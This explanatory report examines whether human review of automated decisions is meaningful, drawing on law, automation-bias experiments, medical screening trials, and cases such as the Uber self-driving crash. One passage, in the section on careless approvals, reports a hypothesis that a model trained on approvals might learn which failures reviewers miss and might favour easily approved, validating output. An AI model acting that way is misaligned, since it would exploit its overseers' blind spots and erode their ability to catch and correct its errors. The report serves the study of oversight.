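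An earlier draft also covered systems whose output was a key factor in a person's decision. That would have been closer to the European ruling on SCHUFA. The agency removed this part in 2025, so a business can now avoid the rules by showing that somebody analysed the output, however heavily that person relied on it.

In September 2026, California also banned firing decisions made by AI alone. The word "alone" raises the same difficulty as "solely" in the GDPR, since an employer could try to comply by having a manager click to approve the decision. A bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025 would have required more. If an employer relied mainly on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, a human reviewer would have had to examine the output and gather other relevant information, such as personnel files or a supervisor's evaluation. Gathering documents leaves a paper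 trail that a click doesn't, though the reviewer could still collect them without reading them.

Requiring a qualified professional to make a decision doesn't ensure that they think it through. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from using AI to deny care on medical grounds. A qualified clinician must make that decision and consider the patient's history and circumstances, so clinicians can't legally sign a batch of denials without opening them. But state rules requiring a doctor's review didn't prevent the bulk denials at Cigna.

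### Proving that a review was real

The main rules can be compared by what an organisation could prove from its ordinary files.

| Rule | What ordinary files can show | What they leave open | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as regulators interpret it | The reviewer's authority and qualifications | Whether she influenced the result | In force |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Design of the system, training, assigned staff | Whether oversight catches errors | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
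| UK Article 22A | Authority, training, time of approval | Whether she considered the data in each case | In force, with guidance still in draft |
| California privacy regulations | Authority, training | Whether she analysed the output | Existing users must comply by January 2027 |

The UK's draft criteria show why these rules are easier to satisfy on paper than in practice. An employer can prove that a reviewer has influence, authority and training with a job description, a workflow diagram and a certificate, and can reuse these documents for thousands of decisions. The other two criteria, that the reviewer assessed the decision and took the relevant data into account, need evidence from each case. An employer short of money will naturally put its effort into the first three.

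The ICO tells organisations to keep a record of how the person was involved. A log entry that says "reviewed" would comply in form but prove little. Some records are harder to produce without doing the work:

- The reviewer's own conclusion, saved before the system showed her its recommendation.
- A fact in her notes that matters to the case and was missing from the draft, such as something the applicant told her on the phone.
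- The original draft alongside the final decision, so that a court can see what she changed.
- The number of cases she closed each day, which shows whether she could have read them.
- The results of tests with planted errors, which show whether reviewers in that office catch mistakes.

None of these records proves that somebody thought about a particular family's application. A reviewer who catches 80% of planted errors could still have skimmed that application. But an organisation with several such records would have far better evidence of real human involvement than Uber gave in Amsterdam.

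Regulators could also combine weak signals. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) described advice that organisations' monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. This is a sensible first step. A reviewer who routinely agrees has a good defence if she can explain ten of her recent approvals from the files. If she can't, she probably hasn't been reading the files.

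Somebody has to ask for this evidence, but the law can make that less likely. In the UK, the duty to tell people about an automated decision and let them contest it applies only if there was no meaningful human involvement. An organisation that wrongly believes its reviewers are doing their job will therefore not send the notice that might have prompted someone to challenge the decision. A candidate rated red gets an ordinary rejection letter and has no reason to suspect that the manager only glanced at her score.

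The AI Act partly avoids this problem. When an organisation bases a significant decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, people who believe the decision has harmed them have a right to an explanation. They don't have to prove that the human review was empty. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, so the family that was refused a grant could learn that software had calculated their income and ask someone to check the figure against the payslip.

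## Which changes make people review more carefully?

Good records help a court decide whether anyone reviewed a case, but they don't make the caseworker more likely to open the payslip. Researchers have tested several changes that might. The best-supported one, which comes first here, was tested in a trial with over 100,000 patients, though the trial measured how many errors people caught, not how carefully they read. Some of the others are proposals that nobody has tried on people who oversee AI.

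### Sending extra readers to the riskiest cases

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every scan. In the MASAI trial, Kristina Lång and colleagues tested whether an AI system could pick out the scans that need two readers. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to ordinary double reading or to a new procedure, in which the AI system first scored each scan for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI system marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk scans.

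The team published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, and the table combines them with earlier figures from the same trial.

| | Double reading | Reading directed by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Cancers found before the next screening | 93 | 82 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
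| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main purpose was to check that the new procedure didn't miss many more cancers that would come to light before the next screening. It didn't, though the apparent fall in these cancers from 93 to 82 could be due to chance. The radiologists also did 44% less reading.

This trial is good evidence that an organisation can safely cut the amount of human review if it directs the rest well. It is weaker evidence about whether people read more carefully, because the software's marks may have helped radiologists find the additional cancers, and the trial can't separate that help from the effect of sorting the scans. Finding the 76 additional cancers also didn't lead to a similar drop in cancers found later, so some may have been slow-growing tumours that would have caused no trouble for years.

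Sorting may make readers more attentive to some scans and less attentive to others. Cancer is much more common among scans that score 10, and people search better when they expect to find something. Cancer is even rarer among the other scans than it was before sorting, so the single reader may be more likely to miss it. In this trial, any such loss was evidently too small to spoil the overall result.

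A grants office that copied the idea would need a risk score that doesn't miss the same errors as the drafting system. A system that counts a back payment as monthly income may still give its total a high confidence score. If the office used that score to sort cases, the mistaken refusal would get the least attention. Adding a second reviewer to risky cases may work better than giving one reviewer more time. In the student-prediction experiment described earlier, extra seconds hardly helped people who had already seen the AI's wrong answer.

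### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The caseworker normally sees the AI's refusal before she has formed her own view. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts this process at the moment of decision, for example by making her decide before she sees the AI's decision. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic pauses for the same purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions on 199 online workers. Participants saw a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some had no AI. Two groups saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also saw a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The other three groups each had a forcing function:

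- Participants chose for themselves, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- Participants waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while the screen claimed that the AI was processing the image.
- Participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

People with a forcing function followed wrong suggestions significantly less often than people who saw the suggestion and explanation at once. They still followed some, including when they would have done better alone.

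Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A company that chose its review screen by asking users which one they liked would tend to pick one that did less to reduce overreliance. The forcing functions also helped people less if they scored low on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort, and these people may be the most likely to skim.

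A delay also takes up time. If the caseworker had to wait 30 seconds for each of her 200 drafts, she would spend 100 of her 336 usable minutes waiting, unless she could read the file in the meantime.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 participants predicted violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, and the functions did worst among people with a low need for cognition. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research finding that forcing functions can make automation bias worse. The meal experiment shows that forcing functions can work, but an office can't assume they will work on its own cases.

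Another version shows people part of the AI's solution and leaves them to work out the rest. In a test that *AI Watchdog* summarises, people relied on wrong answers less when they saw a partial solution than when they saw no explanation, and less still when they saw the complete solution. This suggests that more effort doesn't always lead to better review. The complete solution may have made the mistake easier to see.

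### Making the check easier

An office can also make checking easier. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people and found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. *AI Watchdog* also cites research in which users checked and corrected AI data analysis better when the software broke it into steps and assumptions they could edit.

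These findings fit the earlier calculation, in which careful reading saved the reviewer only about 13 seconds a case in expected penalties and took far longer than that. If the screen linked each part of the income total to the matching line on the payslip, and this let her catch just as many faults in only ten seconds more than skimming takes, careful reading would save her more time than it took.

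Like the payslip question discussed earlier, though, such links would help only with the mistakes that the designer foresaw.

### Should the clinician or the AI go first?

*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) examined the order of judgement in four studies of clinicians reading knee scans, heart traces, spinal X-rays or short endoscopy videos. In one arrangement, the clinicians saw the AI's advice with the case. In another, they recorded their own diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the advice.

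The team also tried a third arrangement, in which the first clinician never sees the AI's answer. If the clinician and the AI agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second clinician judges the case independently and makes the final decision.

| Correct diagnoses | Knee scans | Heart traces | X-rays | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
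| AI's advice first | 84% | 82% | not tested | not tested |
| Clinician first, then AI | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Second clinician settles disagreements | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

In both studies that compared the two orders, clinicians did better when they saw the AI's advice first than when they judged first. This is compatible with the meal experiment because Buçinca and colleagues looked mainly at cases where the AI was wrong, while Cabitza and colleagues counted all cases, and the AI was right in most of them. Someone who commits to an answer first has some protection against bad advice but may also resist good advice. The radiologists who judged first were right about 76% of the time, and seeing the AI's opinion raised this only to 77%.

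The clinicians who saw the advice first didn't just copy it either. With heart traces, the AI was right 70% of the time and the clinicians 82%, so they must have corrected at least 40% of the AI's mistakes.

Neither comparison settles the question. The radiologists used each order on a different half of the knee scans, and one half may have been easier. The study of heart traces randomly split 44 people, many of them with little expertise, into two groups and used only 20 traces. Seeing good advice first may help an inexperienced reader, but an expert whose job is to catch the AI's errors has more reason to make a judgment before seeing its advice.

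### Bringing in a second person when the two disagree

The third arrangement did best in three of the four studies, although its lead on X-rays was too small to be significant. Its accuracy depends on three ways of reaching the right answer. If clinicians are right with probability *H* and the AI with probability *A*, and their mistakes are independent, the expected accuracy is:

*HA* + (1 − *H*)*AH* + *H*(1 − *A*)*H*

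The first term covers cases where the first clinician and the AI are both right. In the second, only the AI is right and the second clinician agrees with it. In the third, only the first clinician is right and the second agrees with her. For the knee scans, the three terms are 60.8%, 14.6% and 11.6%, which add up to the 87% in the table.

The formula also shows why this failed with heart traces. The clinicians reading them were right only 54% of the time, so asking another one was little better than tossing a coin.

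If the first person judges without seeing the AI's answer, they can't simply approve it. Having a second person handle only the cases where the first person and the AI disagree also takes fewer judgements than making everyone judge twice. For 100 knee scans, clinicians would make about 132 judgements this way, compared with 200 if they judged before and after seeing the AI's advice, and 100 if they saw the advice first.

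However, Cabitza and colleagues only simulated it, using answers that participants had already recorded, and didn't test it with people working together. In a real hospital, the second clinician may guess that the AI disagreed with a colleague, and the first may take less care, expecting someone else to catch any mistakes. When the first clinician and the AI make the same mistake, nobody reviews the case again. At the accuracy rates for knee scans, that would happen in nearly 5% of cases.

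The grants office could try a version of this. The caseworker would work out the family's monthly income from the payslip without seeing the draft, and the software would compare her figure with the AI's. If the two differed, the file would go to a colleague. The office would lose some of the time the AI was meant to save, so it might do this only for refusals.

### Holding reviewers to account

A reviewer may take more care if she expects to explain her decision, depending on what she has to explain. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in an experiment published in 2000. Students tracked a target and monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, using an automated aid that sometimes missed a problem or gave a wrong instruction.

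The researchers told some students that they would be held accountable for their overall performance, and others for the accuracy of their decisions, their response time or their tracking. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy were less likely to miss a problem that the aid hadn't reported, and less likely to follow an instruction that the gauges contradicted. Accountability for response time or tracking didn't bring the same benefit.

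An office that counts closed cases already holds its caseworkers accountable for speed. On this evidence, that kind of accountability probably won't make them check much more.

The result doesn't transfer easily to experienced staff. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, telling professional pilots that they would be accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. But careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable, so an employer can't count on an announcement to make staff feel that way.

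In a 1999 review of research on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that it encourages open-minded thinking mainly when people learn before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. When people know what the audience wants, they tend to provide it. If a caseworker's manager has praised the new AI system all month, asking her to justify her decisions to him may just lead her to find better arguments for agreeing with the system.

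This research suggests that the office could tell reviewers that somebody will choose a few of each week's decisions at random, approvals as well as rejections, and ask the reviewers how they reached them. The person asking should know the rules and have no stake in the answer. A few conversations a week would take much less time than writing a reason for every case, though nobody has shown how many more AI errors reviewers would catch.

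### Gates before the results are visible

A researcher who has seen an exciting result may want it to be true, and so find reasons to accept the method behind it. Asking her to approve the method before she sees the result removes that temptation, just as scientists sometimes register a study's design before they collect data.

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* tested a workflow for AI-assisted social science that required a person to choose the research question, approve the method for establishing cause and effect, and decide whether to publish. The first two decisions came before the final results were visible. Fixed code prepared the data and ran the statistics, rather than code the AI wrote for each study.

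Of 100 runs of this workflow, 16% ended in a critical failure, such as an invented reference or a conclusion that the results didn't support. The same AI model failed in 72% of 100 runs with no gates and no fixed code.

Most of that gap can't be attributed to the gates, because the fixed code changed at the same time. A smaller experiment of 80 runs separated their effects.

| Critical failures | With human gates | Without human gates |
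|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Code written by the AI | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

The gates appear to have helped in each row. Across both rows, 13 of 40 runs failed with gates and 21 of 40 failed without them. The difference is promising but not quite large enough to rule out chance.

The scoring also favoured the gates, because a run counted as a success if the person refused to publish a flawed study. That makes sense if the aim is to keep bad research out of journals, but a gatekeeper who refused everything would have had a perfect score. A fairer test would also count how many sound studies the gatekeepers turned away.

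Some evidence suggests that the gates were effective. In the main experiment, independent experts judged the method not credible in 35 of the 100 gated runs, yet only 16 runs counted as failures. At least 19 of those 35 flawed studies, more than half, therefore didn't count as failures, presumably because a gatekeeper stopped them. The paper didn't track how the gatekeepers worked at the gates, so another team can't learn from it how to get the same result.

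The experiment doesn't show that the timing mattered either, since no group had the same gates after the results. In one of the paper's own examples, the last gate, which came after the results, made the difference. The AI had proposed to measure the effect of a Chinese health-insurance scheme by comparing rural and urban residents, but the two groups were already diverging before the scheme began. Early drafts understated this problem, and the person in charge refused to approve publication.

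### Making review work less tedious

People may also review badly because the work is dull and seems pointless. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, published in 2026, followed eight university tutors for three months. As part of their ordinary job, the tutors read conversations between students and an AI learning assistant, with a target of at least five a week, and wrote feedback on how the assistant should behave.

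The tutors found the task manageable but repetitive, and they couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. One said that it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". After two months, the researchers made six changes:

- a filter for choosing which conversations to review
- a button to save a conversation for later
- a page for discussing conversations with other tutors
- comments on the tutors' own feedback
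- a way to send a message to the student
- one update to the assistant, based on the feedback so far.

The tutors particularly valued the filter and the discussion page. The update helped some of them see the point of the work, but they still doubted that their individual comments mattered. They also contradicted each other, and one tutor noticed that he had treated a behaviour as a problem in one chat and its opposite as a problem in another. A better screen can reveal these contradictions, but someone in charge of the course has to decide how the assistant should behave.

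The study has no figures on how many of the assistant's errors the tutors found, and the tutors used the new features for only about three weeks. A filter could make the review worse, because if tutors choose the most interesting conversations, a dull one containing a serious mistake may go unread. An office could avoid this by assigning some cases at random and letting reviewers choose the rest.

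Telling reviewers what happened to their corrections seems the safest idea to borrow. It takes little effort, and it would address the doubt that remained after all six changes.

### Breaks, rotation and practice without AI

Mitchell and colleagues recommend the widest range of measures for organisations: enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, shifts, regular practice without AI, training in how AI systems fail, and separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits from an approval. They also suggest asking reviewers brief questions at important moments, such as "what evidence would change your mind?" They argue for these measures but don't test them, and much of the support comes from other fields.

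| Measure | Main evidence | Tested on people overseeing AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Experiments with online workers and clinicians | Yes, with mixed results |
| Planted errors | Airport screening, and feedback on hidden defects in code | Partly |
| Rotation between automated and manual work | A 1996 flight-simulation experiment | On older automation |
| Breaks and shifts | Experiments on watching for rare signals | Carried over |
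| Separating the reviewer from the beneficiary | Pollution auditors in Gujarat | Carried over |
| Practice without AI | Signs that unaided skill declines | The decline, but not the remedy |
| Rewards for careful review | Mostly argument | Little direct evidence |

The case for breaks goes back to Norman Mackworth's experiments for the British air force, published in 1948. People watched a pointer move around a dial and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour, but not if they rested every half hour. Reading files is more varied than watching a dial, so breaks may help less in an office, and they can't help a reviewer who wasn't reading to begin with.

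The evidence for rotation comes from a task closer to AI oversight. In the 1996 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy asked people to monitor an automated engine display while they also flew a simulator. The participants detected few of the automation's failures. Some then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they caught significantly more of its failures than people who had only monitored it.

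A grants office could copy this by having each caseworker decide a few applications a day without an AI draft. Deciding three of her 56 files this way would add little work, and the office could compare her decisions with the AI's. Nobody knows whether ten minutes of income calculations would have the same effect as ten minutes of engine monitoring.

Such practice may also help people keep their skills over the long term. In a 2025 study of Polish endoscopy centres, doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The patients or workload may also have changed, so AI may not have caused the decline. The study also doesn't show that regular practice would have prevented it.

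Adding a second reviewer doesn't reliably reduce errors. In another flight-simulator experiment by Skitka and colleagues, two-person crews made about as many automation-related errors as people working alone. A second reviewer probably helps more if she judges independently, as in the simulated arrangement for settling disagreements, than if she watches the same screen and agrees.

### When the remedy becomes a ritual

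Any of these measures can become another step that people complete without thinking. The clearest example is requiring people to give a reason. In the first week, the caseworker writes that she has checked the March payslip and found no one-off payments. In a busy month, she shortens this to "payslip checked". A colleague then passes round a sentence that managers never query, and soon everyone pastes it.

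In 2017, Michael Wang and colleagues analysed more than 23,000 progress notes from an American hospital whose software tracked where the text came from. Clinicians had typed 18% of the text and copied 46% from elsewhere, and the software had imported the rest. Much of the copying was probably harmless, because a patient's history doesn't change from one day to the next. But a reader couldn't assume that a detailed paragraph meant somebody had thought about the patient that day.

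Asking reviewers to judge first can become performative in the same way. If the caseworker must enter an income figure before seeing the AI's draft, she may type any plausible number, read the draft and then change her answer to match. The record would make it look as if she had considered the case twice. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a similar problem with monitoring reviewers, because people adapt to whatever an organisation measures.

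Some remedies leave evidence that a tick doesn't, so an office can check for this decline. It could take a sample of files, work out the correct income for each and compare it with the caseworker's first figure. If the first figures become less accurate over the months while the final ones still match the AI's, people are typing guesses to unlock the draft. If caseworkers give written reasons, the office could remove the names from twenty of them and ask a colleague to match each reason to its file. If she can't do better than chance, the reasons contain nothing specific to the cases.

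Asking reviewers for explanations less often may also slow the decline. A reviewer who explains three decisions a week to someone who reads her answers has more reason to think about each decision than one who fills in 200 text boxes a day that nobody reads.

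## Is a hollow review worse than no review?

Suppose the grants office has tried some of these changes and its caseworkers still catch only one wrong refusal in ten. The director might keep the checkpoint, since catching one is better than catching none. But she may have bought the system, or dropped an older safeguard, because she believed the caseworkers would catch the system's mistakes. In that case the checkpoint could be leaving families worse off than they would be without it.

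### How human review can protect a faulty system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, the legal and policy scholar Ben Green (2021) makes this argument about governments. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on how people should oversee public-sector algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some rely on officials' discretion to depart from its advice, and seven say human input must be "meaningful". He compared these requirements with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people can't reliably meet any of them.

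Some of Green's evidence is about people trusting software too much. London police judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Other evidence is about people rejecting software's advice. American judges often overrode a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which kept more people in jail. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. These judges were using their discretion rather than rubber-stamping, and in Green's view they made the results worse. A judge may know something about a defendant that the tool doesn't take into account, but that is a less convincing explanation for the racial gap.

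Green's second objection is that the promise of human review makes faulty systems acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court knew about concerns over errors and bias, so it required a written warning and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld the sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use the score if it can't change any sentence, and if it can, the court is depending on judges to recognise when it is wrong.

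Green also describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers, with the chief saying "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". Yet according to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated properly, but the chief and the companies were responsible for giving them such a system. Toro-Tobon sees a similar shift of responsibility in medicine, where American, European and international health bodies recommend that clinicians review AI outputs.

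In these cases, courts and officials used human review to justify or defend a system, but the cases don't show that anyone would have given up the system without it. *Loomis* comes closest, because the court made the judge's discretion a condition of using the score.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who have limited control over an automated system but take the blame when it fails. Elish compares them to the front of a car, which engineers design to crumple in a crash and so protect the people inside. In her account, the blame protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

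In one of her cases, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The car didn't need Vasquez's approval to drive, so she was "on the loop" rather than in it.

The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the sequence in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in an emergency and relied on Vasquez to step in. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that the design included no way to alert her. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the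 crash, and WSIU (2023) reports that she told police Herzberg "came out of nowhere".

Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which the NTSB said "removed a layer of safety redundancy". Elish cites a report that the Volvo system would probably have stopped the car before it reached Herzberg.

Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and would not rule out charges against the driver. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and in 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

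The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen its force. But it also called such distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", and listed Uber's failure to guard against it as a contributing cause. Both Vasquez and Uber contributed to the death, but only Vasquez faced criminal charges.

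Blame doesn't always stay with the operator. Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots let the plane stall. All 228 people on board died. The official crash report focused mainly on the pilots, according to Reuters' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash*. In May 2026, however, a Paris appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter, finding them "solely and entirely responsible", according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*. The conviction came 17 years after the crash, each company was fined €225,000, and both said they would appeal, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026).

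The caseworker is in a position similar to Vasquez's. If the family complains, the director can point to the caseworker's signed confirmation, discipline her and keep sending her colleagues 200 drafts a day. Without that confirmation, the director would find it harder to avoid questions about why the office chose a system that miscalculates income.

### Could careless approvals train worse systems?

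Mitchell and colleagues suggest that hollow reviews could also do harm by distorting how AI models are trained. Developers often train models on human feedback, and if they treat approvals as signs of success, a tired reviewer's click counts as much as a careful reviewer's judgement. Training could then unintentionally favour whatever people approve most easily, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are quick to skim. A model might even learn which failures reviewers tend to miss.

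This is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential" and don't test it, but they cite research in which people preferred and trusted AI models that validated them more than another person would, so approval can reward the wrong qualities. Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by training one copy of a model on approvals from reviewers with time to read and another on approvals from hurried reviewers, then comparing how many hidden errors each produces.

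The risk arises only if a developer trains on the approvals, so the grants office could ask its supplier whether it does. A supplier could reduce the risk by training only on approvals that someone had checked independently. Removing the review would end the careless approvals, but the supplier would also lose any real corrections.

### What a weak review still does

Even a poor reviewer stops some errors, and some reviewers catch more than they appear to. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Green cites this study but thinks most of the evidence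 points the other way. The study is still a good reason to test a review before removing it.

Requiring a named person to sign may also deter deliberate abuse. A manager who wanted to refuse every applicant from one neighbourhood would need caseworkers to sign the letters, and one of them might object. A signature is a weak deterrent to carelessness. Jeffrey Stephan signed thousands of affidavits a month in his own name without reading them. But because his name was on them, a homeowner's lawyers knew whom to question, and his testimony helped expose the practice.

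The checkpoint also gives someone a chance to object. If a colleague discovers that the system counts back payments as monthly income, the caseworker can start stopping the affected letters the next day. Without a checkpoint, she would have to persuade somebody to change the software or switch it off while the letters kept going out. An office that removes the step may also lose the staff who know the rules, and rebuilding that knowledge could take years. These benefits depend on the caseworker having real power to stop a letter.

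Finally, people may be owed a human decision no matter how accurate the software is. Reuben Binns argued in 2020 that treating someone as an individual requires human judgement, because rules written in advance can't anticipate every circumstance. Aziz Huq, a law professor, argued the same year against a general right to a human decision and preferred a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Green takes a middle position, that people are needed for decisions that involve ethical judgement or depend on context.

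If Binns is right, the family has a claim to a person's attention even if the system makes fewer mistakes than the caseworker. The caseworker's tick doesn't meet that claim, because she never considered their circumstances. It also makes it harder for them to discover that nobody did. Binns's argument therefore strongly supports repairing the review rather than keeping it as it is.

### When a weak check replaces a better one

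Whether a weak review helps depends largely on what else the organisation changes because of it. Suppose the grants system produces 100 wrong decisions a month, caseworkers stop 10% of the errors they see, and an automatic comparison with tax records stops 30%. In the table, caseworkers are assumed to catch the same share of errors whether or not the comparison has already removed some.

| Safeguards in use | Errors stopped | Errors that reach families |
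|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| Human review only | 10 | 90 |
| Comparison with tax records only | 30 | 70 |
| Both | 37 | 63 |

If the office already runs the comparison, adding the review spares seven families a wrong decision. If managers then drop the comparison because "a person checks every letter", 20 more families get a wrong decision than before the review was added. On these figures, adding the review reduces the expected number of wrong decisions only if the chance that it leads managers to drop the comparison is below about 26%.

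Even without dropping the comparison completely, the managers could lose the benefit of the review by letting the comparison deteriorate until it stopped 22% of errors instead of 30%. The office could also lose the benefit by becoming less careful about what it buys. With no other safeguard, a review that stops 10% of errors can offset at most about an 11% increase in the system's errors.

In the Uber crash, the company was relying on a safety driver while a technical safeguard, Volvo's braking system, was off. The Los Angeles Times reported that Uber had disabled the system to reduce erratic driving, so the crash doesn't show that Uber did so because it had a safety driver. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's braking available again while its own software was driving, so it had never strictly had to choose between the driver and the brakes.

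Neither Green nor Elish measures how often organisations weaken other safeguards after adding a human review. A manager could look for signs of this in her own office by listing every decision that someone justified by saying a person checks the output, such as buying the system, accepting its error rate or cancelling an audit. She could then ask whether the office would make each decision again if it knew that reviewers catch one error in ten. If it wouldn't, the hollow review is probably doing harm.

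### Green's proposal

Green wants agencies to prove that a review works before they rely on it. In the first stage of his proposal, an agency would explain in writing why it should use the algorithm at all. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the software was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that purpose.

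If the agency wants people to oversee the algorithm, it must show by experiment that they can. Green suggests starting with laypeople, because such tests are quick and cheap, and then testing the staff who would do the job. The agency would keep monitoring the staff after the system went live. In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, which the public or an elected body must approve before anyone uses the system. One of his models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

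This would make the people who choose the system accountable for it. Green doesn't want to excuse staff completely, but he thinks their blame should depend on whether anyone could reasonably have expected them to do the job. The director would also learn the caseworkers' catch rate before deciding which other safeguards she could do without.

The proposal has drawbacks. A small city office may not be able to run experiments, and the delay would harm families if the existing process made more mistakes than the new system. Public approval could also become a formality if councillors didn't read the reports closely. The first stage seems more useful, and an office could start small by giving its caseworkers drafts with known errors before buying the system.

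### Choosing what to do with a hollow review

An organisation that finds its review is hollow has four main options.

| Option | What it requires | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the review | Time, evidence, real power to reject, and tests of how many errors reviewers catch | The organisation for the review as a whole, and the reviewer for cases she had the means to judge |
| Reserve it for fewer cases | A reliable way to choose the cases, and sample checks of the rest | Whoever decides which cases go unread |
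| Replace it with an automated check and say so | Tests on realistic errors, notice to those affected, and a person who handles objections | The senior manager who approved the check |
| Don't deploy the system | Staff to decide cases without it, or another way to improve the service | The organisation, including for human mistakes and delays |

Repairing a hollow review makes sense when the decision needs human judgement and reviewers can realistically catch the errors. But Green warns that even a perfect review can't justify a system that is wrong in principle. If police shouldn't use facial recognition to monitor a neighbourhood, officers who check every match carefully will only make the programme harder to oppose.

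Reviewing fewer cases is often more practical. If 40 of the caseworker's 200 daily drafts are refusals, she could review them all at six minutes each in 240 minutes, well within the 336 she has. The office could release the awards automatically and check a sample. It would have to accept some wrong awards. Some may be too low, so families would need an easy way to challenge the amount.

Automation suits decisions that need little discretion, if the automated check has passed a realistic test. Green would rely mainly on the algorithm in such cases if it is trustworthy, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the decisions worse. In Anthropic's coding study, an automated check stopped far more errors than people did. However, some laws require a person to be involved, and a check that uses the same income calculation as the draft would repeat any error in that calculation. The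 organisation must also remove the claim of human review from its letters and records, or the family will still believe that a person considered their case.

An organisation shouldn't deploy the system when the decision needs a lot of discretion and the software is unreliable, or when it can't make any of the other options work. For example, the grants office shouldn't use the system to draft refusals if it can't spare 240 minutes a day to read them and has no automated check that reliably catches the wrong ones.
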